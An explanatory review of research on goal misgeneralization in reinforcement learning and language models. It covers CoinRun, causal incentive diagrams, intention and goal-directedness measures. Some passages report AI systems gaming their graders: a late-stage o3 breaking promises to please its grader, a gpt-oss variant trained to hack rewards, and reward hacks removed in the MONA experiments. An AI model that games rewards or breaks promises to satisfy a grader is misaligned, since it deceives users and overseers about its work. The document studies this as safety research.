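Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun to demonstrate the problem. In this video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns the only reward, 10. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

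The reward was correct throughout. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earned the same reward in training because the coin was always at the end.

In a simplified model of the incentives, C is the coin's position, L is the level's layout, D is the agent's moves, P is the place it reaches and R is the reward, which is 10 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent sees C and L. The arrows are C → D, L → D, D → P, L → P, P → R and C → R. In training, the layout never changes and the coin is always at the end. In the test, the coin is at the end half the time and on a ledge the other half, and every level has a new pit in the way.

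| Policy | Training reward | Test, coin at the end | Test, coin on the ledge | Average test reward | Responds to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 | gets it | gets it | 10 | yes |
| Go right | 10 | gets it | runs past it | 5 | no |
| Repeat the moves from training | 10 | falls into the pit | falls into the pit | 0 | no |
| Go right, but freeze if the coin is elsewhere | 10 | gets it | stands still | 5 | yes |

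All four policies are optimal in training, so they have the same training incentives. The place P has an instrumental control incentive (ICI), because the reward would fall from 10 to 0 if P alone took the value it would have had if the agent had stood still. The coin's position has no ICI because the agent can't move the coin. It also has no response incentive, because the policy "go right" is optimal and doesn't depend on where the coin is.

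In the test, an optimal policy has to go wherever the coin is, so C gains a response incentive. The graph has the same arrows in both models and admits a response incentive on C in both. Only the probabilities of the layouts and the coin's positions differ.

An agent's failure to respond to a variable that has a response incentive in the test is not a reliable sign of misgeneralization either. This criterion gives the right answer for the first two policies, but it also counts the policy that repeats its old moves, which doesn't respond to the coin but fails because it can't handle a pit. The policy that freezes does respond, though uselessly. Adding the test reward to the criterion doesn't fix this, because the freezing policy and "go right" both average 5.

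Carey's definition of intent, which applies to a chosen policy, doesn't solve this problem. The four policies make the same moves in every training level, so in the training model the definition assigns them all the same intentions.

An agent can also misgeneralize while responding to the right objects. In another of Langosco and colleagues' environments, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only for opening chests, which uses up one key per chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent still opened chests, but it first went out of its way to collect all the keys, including the half it could not use.

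### Putting the coin elsewhere during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further.

Suppose the coin is on the ledge in a fraction q of the simplified model's training levels. "Go right" then earns 10(1 − q) on average, while "go to the coin" earns 10. As soon as q exceeds zero, "go right" is no longer optimal and C has a response incentive, even though "go to the coin" earns an average of only 0.2 points more per level when q = 0.02. The agents' behaviour, by contrast, changed gradually.

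A maze experiment shows the difference more clearly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training, placing it anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarging that region. Once the region has more than one square, an optimal policy has to respond to the cheese. Yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Training therefore included an incentive to respond to the cheese, but the policy had only partly learned to do so.

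The reverse may also occur. Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was moved, the agent missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests that it responded weakly to the coin without any incentive to do so. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, so it probably hit the coin only by accident. When they placed the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it wherever it was in the test.

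The goal an agent learns can change even without additional rewards. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), one agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information for those levels. It learned to go for the coin, while a standard agent with the same reward information did not.

More varied training is a sensible remedy, but designers have to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues give an example in which the agent's own success creates the new situation. In a small gridworld, an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agent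 often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and it switched to apples once they were gone.

### Definitions that refer to a learned goal

The published definitions of goal misgeneralization look at the policy itself and how it behaves in the new situation. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that the policy produces. One explanation is that an agent was pursuing some reward function R. The other is that a "device" was following some fixed rule d from observations to actions. The probabilities of the trajectory under the two explanations are

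$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are prior probabilities over reward functions and rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its test trajectories. In other words, it does badly by the intended reward, but pursuing some reward function explains its behaviour better than following a rule does.

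They checked this in a 20-by-20 gridworld where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. They generated the paths from hand-written rules that imitate each kind of failure. A lower number in the middle columns means the path is more likely under that explanation.

| Behaviour in the test | −log p, agent | −log p, device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
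| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The calculation correctly classifies both the misgeneralizing policy and the successful one as goal-directed, and the misgeneralizing policy's low reward then distinguishes it from the successful one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that choosing a sensible prior over objectives is hard.

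Shah and colleagues object that this definition doesn't require the system to be capable of the intended task. An agent that walks purposefully to the wrong place might be unable to do anything else, and they would call that a capability failure. Their own definition requires that a little tuning be enough to get the system to do the intended task. A goal fits the system's behaviour if the system performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

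Their flight-booking example makes every term exact. An assistant gives each flight the score

$$\theta_{\text{cost}}\cdot\text{cost} + \theta_{\text{stops}}\cdot\text{stops} + \theta_{\text{night}}\cdot\text{night}$$

and books the flight with the highest score. Its user, Alice, has true weights of (−1, −5, −3), so she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. She once chose a nonstop night flight costing 7 over a one-stop night flight costing 4 and a one-stop day flight costing 8. By her weights, the three score −10, −12 and −13. But weights of (1, −5, 2) give scores of 9, 1 and 3 and so predict the same choice. They also predict her other choice in the training data.

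An assistant that learns those weights prefers expensive night flights. Offered a nonstop day flight costing 4 and a nonstop night flight costing 8, it scores them 4 and 10 and books the night flight. Alice would have scored them −4 and −11. If tuning means changing the three weights, this is goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues' definition, because the assistant is capable of booking the flights Alice wants and its behaviour fits another goal perfectly.

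Usually the goal isn't written down as three numbers, and several goals may fit what a policy does. The CoinRun agent might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. Across 950 images, those values did not discernibly depend on whether the coin was present. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies, and neither proxy was the coin.

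*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This criticism applies to both definitions, because Langosco and colleagues' result depends on the prior, and Shah and colleagues ask only whether one *can* view the behaviour as performing a task. This dependence on the observer is tolerable in CoinRun, where almost any observer would settle on one of two goals, but it could matter a great deal for a system with many plausible goals.

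### A theorem about agents that generalize well

The research behind the incentive criteria treats generalization as a separate subject. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* (Everitt, Hammond and colleagues) lists two questions under predicting what agents do: what behaviour is incentivized, and how agents generalize to new situations. The series by the Causal Incentives Working Group includes generalization among its topics but ends with a post on reward hacking. That post announced another on misgeneralization, which never appeared. A reader who asked about it was told that its content would come largely from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024).

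The paper is about agents that adapt successfully to changes in their environment. These changes are local interventions, such as moving an object or hiding an input, and random mixtures of them. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent's regret stays below a bound δ under all these changes, then in almost all environments its policies contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect utility. The model's errors shrink to zero as δ does. Richens and Everitt prove this by finding the mixtures at which the agent's best decision switches and calculating the environment's probabilities from them.

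A misgeneralizing agent doesn't satisfy the theorem's premise. In the simplified test above, "go right" has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5, so the theorem implies nothing about what the agent has learned. The theorem also assumes that the utility function is known and unchanged, whereas the CoinRun agent had to learn from experience what its reward depended on, and the coin and the end wall were always together in its training levels. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect utility by changing the environment, which excludes most games, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

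Their discussion of transfer between environments does help explain the failure. Adapting to a change can require knowing which of two correlated variables causes the other, and training data in which the two always vary together may not show which. They call this a hidden causal discovery problem. The CoinRun agent faced a similar problem in identifying the cause of its reward.

A good causal model would not ensure a good goal either. Richens and Everitt show that such a model is enough to optimize any objective defined over its variables, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that pursue many different goals. An agent could therefore use the same knowledge to collect coins or to run past them, and this competence makes a misgeneralized goal dangerous.

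### Does the training reward become the goal?

The argument from two optimal policies assumes that training works perfectly. Researchers also disagree about whether to think of trained systems as maximizing reward at all.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes a policy without becoming the policy's goal. In its example, someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the press, which are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button alters its computations. It still has no reason to seize the button, because doing so would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish away.

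Turner disputes the reply that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that want it. He argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced people who care about other things. His argument is close to the one from two optimal policies, except that reward itself is one of the candidate goals.

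Theorems guarantee that some algorithms will find a reward-maximizing policy, but Turner thinks the theorems' conditions don't hold in realistic settings. The agent would have to explore everything, and an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

A note that Turner added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The CoinRun agents learned by such a method. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. This limit matters because the current-reward agents in the section on tampering evaluate their plans with a reward function, so reward is their goal by construction.

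Defenders of incentive analysis don't need to claim that a trained network reasons about reward. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe incentives as some of the main forces that shape behaviour. They name computational limits, the learning algorithm and the agent's interface with its environment as other forces. They see an advantage in being able to study incentives without fully understanding a system's internal workings. On this view, training that strengthens whatever earns reward will tend to produce the behaviour that incentive analysis predicts, regardless of what happens inside the network. The *MONA* experiments support this, since changing the training incentive removed the hack.

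Turner's argument is consistent with that result. If a hack earns reward and the agent tries it, reinforcement will strengthen the hack. The disagreement is about new situations, where incentive analysis must also assume that the system still acts as if it were maximizing its training reward. The CoinRun agent is a clear counterexample to that assumption, but it is a small network trained from scratch on one game. Language models have already learned a good deal about the world, including what reward is, before reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote that he had not yet tried to analyse how this would change the outcome.

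### What language models learn from reward

Recent accounts of language models' motivations start from the same ambiguity. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) lists rival predictions that powerful systems will be motivated by reward, a mixture of context-dependent habits, or some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. It points out that the same argument supports each prediction, because a system with any of these motivations could behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make various related goals plausible.

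Some of a model's goals may come from outside reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* describes an AI assistant as a character that the underlying model learned to simulate from text, and whose traits largely determine the assistant's behavior. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond the character's, and suggests that longer and more intensive training could make future systems less like characters.

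Experiments have begun to test which goal a model has learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, note that a model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

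The documents have to describe both parties. In early trials, they described one party at a time, and models inferred that others shared that party's preference. A change in behaviour therefore didn't reveal whom the models were trying to please. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might recognize the test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted.

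They applied the method to two stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. If p is the rate of broken promises when the grader rewards completion and q the rate when it rewards honesty, the effect in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion (p) | Grader rewards honesty (q) | Effect in log-odds |
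|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared when the documents concerned harmless coding style, such as single versus double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership as training went on. Comparisons without the grader changed relatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to the documents.

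This is better evidence for reward-seeking than CoinRun would suggest, and it gives some support for using training incentives to predict what a system will pursue. More reinforcement learning made this model behave more like a reward maximizer. But the rewards alone don't determine how much the behaviour changes. The trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and it also depends on what training has reinforced. A version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to hack its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original.

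The results don't refute Turner either. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, while Turner denies only that reward will be the primary thing an agent values. The measurements also hold only for the kinds of task tested. At the early stage, both sets of documents had the side effect of making the model break fewer promises than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty.

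Their test resembles the response incentive criterion in that it changes one variable and checks whether the decision changes. But they intervened on the beliefs of a particular trained model, and compared versions that could have shared the same training diagram. No calculation over that diagram's optimal policies could have revealed that the early and late versions of o3 respond differently to the grader.

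## Can the gap be closed by putting the learned goal into the diagram?

The early and late versions of o3 may share one training diagram, but an analyst could draw a separate diagram for each, using that version's learned goal as the utility. Researchers have also tried to infer aims from a policy, to model how retraining would change the policy, and to work out what success in many environments reveals about an agent. Each approach adds something that the training diagram lacks. To capture goal misgeneralization, an approach must distinguish it from incompetence, where the system pursues nothing well, and from specification gaming, where the system does well by a faulty reward.

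### Replacing the reward with the learned goal

In the simplified coin model of the previous section, the reward R depends on whether the place P that the agent reaches holds the coin. We can instead make the utility node G, which is 10 if the agent reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The only arrow into G comes from P. The moves and the layout d-separate the coin's position C from G, so the graph rules out a response incentive on C. P still has an instrumental control incentive (ICI). The new diagram therefore predicts the "go right" policy's behavior in the test levels, where it heads for a place and ignores the coin.

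If someone supplies the right goal, G, an analyst can also tell the failures apart. In the test, the "go right" policy averages 10 on G but only 5 on the training reward, R, so it is competent at something other than the task. The policy that repeats its old moves falls into the pit and averages 0 on both. A gaming agent scores well on R but badly on the intended outcome, W, so the analyst needs W, R and G to distinguish all three failures.

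The trouble is finding G. R and G are equal throughout training, so no amount of training data favours one diagram over the other.

Behaviour in the test levels rules out some goals but doesn't identify a single one. An agent that runs to the end might be trying to reach the end, the wall, or the farthest point it can get to. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* treats this as a general problem of granularity, because it is hard to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a set time. And if the analyst may choose any goal at all, no policy counts as incompetent. The policy that freezes when the coin isn't at the end perfectly maximizes a utility that assigns 10 to reaching the end when the coin is there and 10 to standing still when it isn't.

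### Intention

Another approach is to start from the policy and ask why the agent chose it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its definition of intention with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get it. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were going to burn anyway.

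The formal definition refines the additive test of intent from the section on tampering, which checks whether an alternative policy would do as well if it had the chosen policy's effect on some variables. In Ward and colleagues' version, the alternative gets that effect only in particular settings of the exogenous variables, and the test must fail with any smaller choice of variables or settings. Restricting the settings excludes lucky results. For example, a recommender may earn reward because a user falls asleep with the app running, but it doesn't intend this, since it would have happened under any policy.

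Whether a variable has an ICI depends only on the decision problem, because the condition must hold under every optimal policy, while intention also depends on which policy the agent chose. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, a recommender earns 1 whenever the user watches. It can match the user's taste for comedy or drama, or it can show addictive content that everyone watches, and both policies are optimal. If we add a variable for whether the user gets hooked, that variable has no ICI, because the policy that matches tastes doesn't depend on it. Yet a recommender that shows addictive content intends to hook users, since if they were hooked anyway, it could show everyone comedy and earn just as much.

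An ICI can also be present without the intention, as with the script that the honest coding agent could only break. But Ward and colleagues prove that the path criterion for ICIs also holds for intention, so the graph alone can't show which of the two a particular agent has.

This definition refers to the agent's utility and beliefs, so it still requires someone to know the goal. Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version that doesn't. The analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent intended that outcome, again provided that no smaller set of outcomes would suffice. The two versions agree for an agent that is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

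The behavioural test gives a sensible answer for CoinRun. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the standard agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so getting the coin was something it intended. Ward and colleagues admit that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is impractical.

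The test is worse at identifying incompetence. The policy that repeats its old moves ignores a coin in front of it, as "go right" does, so the test gives both the same result. The freezing policy stands still when the coin moves. Because this is a change in behaviour, the test counts the policy as intending to get the coin. Ward and colleagues warn that their definition may attribute intentions to any system that adapts, and say that it suits systems that behave like rational agents.

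They also tried the test on GPT-4. When told to make a user say "banana", it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple" instead. Another case was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Perhaps it had, or perhaps the extra sentence made it notice what the text was about. Changing a prompt to guarantee an outcome can also change what the model believes or how it weighs helpfulness against harm.

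### Measuring goal-directedness

Intention is all or nothing. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead measure how well a goal predicts a policy. For one decision with n options, their measure is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid Pa^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The policy $\pi_\beta$ chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). A higher β means a stronger preference for better options, and β = 0 means choosing at random. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better the best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ predicts the agent's behaviour than random guessing does, in average log-probability. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting $\pi_\beta$ also gives that choice a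 probability of 80 percent, so its average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for guessing. The mouse therefore scores 0.19, and one that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

The same calculation works for the four coin policies. Suppose the agent can finish at the end of the level, on the ledge, in the pit or where it started, so that the highest possible score is log 4 = 1.39. In the table, scores for policies that do worse than random have a negative sign, a variant that MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

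| Policy | Training, either goal | Test, coin as goal | Test, end of level as goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.14 |
| Go right | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1.39 |
| Repeat the moves from training | 1.39 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| Go right, but freeze if the coin is elsewhere | 1.39 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In training, every policy gets the top score for both goals. In the test, the measure distinguishes the "go right" policy from the successful policy and the two incompetent ones. A gaming agent would score high on its training reward and low on the intended outcome, so the measure can also distinguish that failure if the analyst knows both the reward and the intended outcome.

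These results depend on considering only two goals. MacDermott and colleagues also define a version of their measure for when the utility is unknown, which searches a class of goals for the one that best predicts the policy's behaviour. If the class includes every utility over places, the policy that repeats its old moves scores 1.39 for the goal of landing in the pit. Every deterministic policy is also maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so they advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

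Their experiments show how the search can return the wrong goal. In a small gridworld with a cliff, they enlarged the goal region from one square to four and measured optimal policies for each region. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because a larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a purpose. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares explained its behaviour better than the reward it had been optimized for.

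They also prove that if a set of variables d-separates the decision from a target, the policy looks at least as directed towards that set as towards the target. In the coin model, place and coin position together determine the reward, so evidence that an agent wants the reward is never stronger than evidence that it wants some combination of place and coin position for its own sake.

Finally, MEG describes behaviour in only one distribution of situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones that correlate with them in training, but they leave this to future work.

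### Tests on language models

A model that fails a task may lack the skill or may not be trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model's performance with what its own skills should allow:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

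Here $\pi_0$ acts at random, and $\pi_c^*$ makes the best use of the model's capabilities $c$, which the researchers estimate from subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would average 18 cm if the model made full use of its measuring skill. Then GD is 0.5.

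They tested eight models available in early 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured blocks less often when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Urging the model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

This separates lack of skill from lack of pursuit, which is half of what a test for misgeneralization must do. But a low score doesn't show whether the model was pursuing something else. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues measured directedness only towards the goal in the prompt. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements.

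*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such a rival goal. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square in small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles the case of the agent that hoarded keys it couldn't use, but the attraction was much weaker here, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs.

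They also tested whether the model's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the maze. They used a probe, a small network trained to read a model's internal activations, to reconstruct a rough map. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on this map, which suggests that the model had mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than a different goal. Some of the matches may be luck, since two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal. Altering the activations at a single layer also did not change the model's moves, so the model may not act on this map.

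Neither experiment bears on gaming, because in both the score matched the task that the researchers had set.

### Adding a node for each rule

One can add to the diagram how the policy came about, rather than infer the goal from a finished policy. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives every variable X a second node, $\tilde X$, for the rule that determines X from its causes. For a decision D, the rule $\tilde D$ is the policy. An arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ means that the policy would change if the rule for X changed and the agent could adapt to it.

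In an example from *Discovering Agents*, a mouse on ice slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the mouse learned that the cheese was now usually on the left, it would go left. It would also adapt if it learned that the ice now made it slip the wrong way most of the time, but not if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese. The paper's algorithm uses this contrast to work out which variable is the decision and which is the utility.

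A system trained by reinforcement learning usually adapts through retraining. Retraining with coins on ledges would produce an agent that fetches them, and retraining with a reward for standing still would produce one that stands still. Unlike the ordinary diagram, one with the new arrows can therefore show that moving the coin before training ends changes the policy, while moving it afterwards changes only the policy's results.

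But this method identifies the training reward as the utility, because the policy adapts to the reward rule, so the learned goal still has no node. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, and say that a frozen policy generally isn't one. Language models may be an exception, since Ward and colleagues argue that GPT-4 adapts to changes described in its prompt. The method's correctness proof also assumes that an agent always breaks ties between equally good policies in the same way. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earn the same reward in training, so the learned goal depends on how the tie is broken, which the graph doesn't represent.

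The method also needs a lot of data. The algorithm changes one rule at a time, and some of its changes must cut a variable off from its causes. For a neural network, each change to a training rule would require another training run. Even then, the results wouldn't distinguish misgeneralization from incompetence, because the policy that repeats its old moves would learn to jump if it were retrained on levels with pits. MacDermott and colleagues add that one can draw the same causal model with or without rule nodes, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

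The rule nodes do show a danger in ordinary incentive analysis. Everitt, Carey and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks, which removes the ICI on users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if designers fit the prediction model to past clicks, a change in how people react to posts will change the predictions and then the recommender's policy. The recommender would again adapt to its influence on people, although the original diagram shows no such incentive. They conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no rule other than a policy depends on another rule.

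A learned goal violates this condition because it depends on the reward and on where the coins were during training. Incentives computed from a learned goal could still describe a network that has stopped learning, but if the network is still training, they could miss ways in which its influence on the world changes its goal.

### What robust performance reveals

Results about environment shifts assume an agent that already generalizes well. According to Richens and Everitt's theorem in the previous section, such an agent's policies are enough to reconstruct a causal model of its environment.

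We can infer a probability from an agent's policy. Suppose an agent guesses whether a hidden coin is at the end of the level or on the ledge, and earns 1 if it is right. The coin is normally at the end with probability q, which we don't know. We tell the agent that we will move the coin to the ledge with probability m and otherwise leave it alone. The coin is then at the end with probability (1 − m)q. As m increases, the agent should switch its guess to the ledge when this probability falls to ½. If it switches at m = 0.375, then q = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

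If the agent isn't quite optimal, the reconstruction may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the agent's regret while that regret is small. The theorem also excludes finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. A later result, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), extends the theorem to agents whose decisions affect the environment.

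None of this identifies the goal, because the theorem takes the utility as given. In the example, we needed to know that the agent valued both correct guesses equally. If it valued finding the coin at the end three times as much, it would switch when (1 − m)q fell to ¼, and the same switching point would imply q = 0.4. The switching point therefore can't distinguish an agent that thinks the coin is likely to be at the end from one that thinks this is less likely but values finding it there more.

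Knowing the goal wouldn't be enough to predict the agent's behavior either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an agent maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They ask what an observer of that training can infer about the agent's choices outside it.

In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. In training, the first succeeds in 40 percent of cases and the second in 60 percent. Doctors then want to use the system for patients whose other medication fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. Only 40 percent of the patients in training had that level, and the data don't show how the other 60 percent would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure to that level. The second treatment's advantage could therefore be anywhere from −40 to +80 percentage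 points. Two causal models that fit the training data equally well lead to opposite recommendations, and nobody can tell from the system's behaviour which one it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule a choice out. The condition is easier to meet if the circumstances the shift imposes were common in training, which is one reason to vary the training environment. The example also includes a failure that is hard to classify, because a system with the right goal and a wrong causal model could choose the worse treatment competently and consistently, just as a system with a different goal might.

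More experiments can help. In the coin-guessing game, we could place the coin ourselves, either at the end or on the ledge, with known probabilities that we vary until the agent switches. This would show how much the agent values each place without relying on its beliefs about where the coin normally is. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh that experiments of this general kind can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result requires an agent that observes everything, maximizes its utility and generalizes perfectly to each new environment, and an observer who is free to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think agents built from language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.
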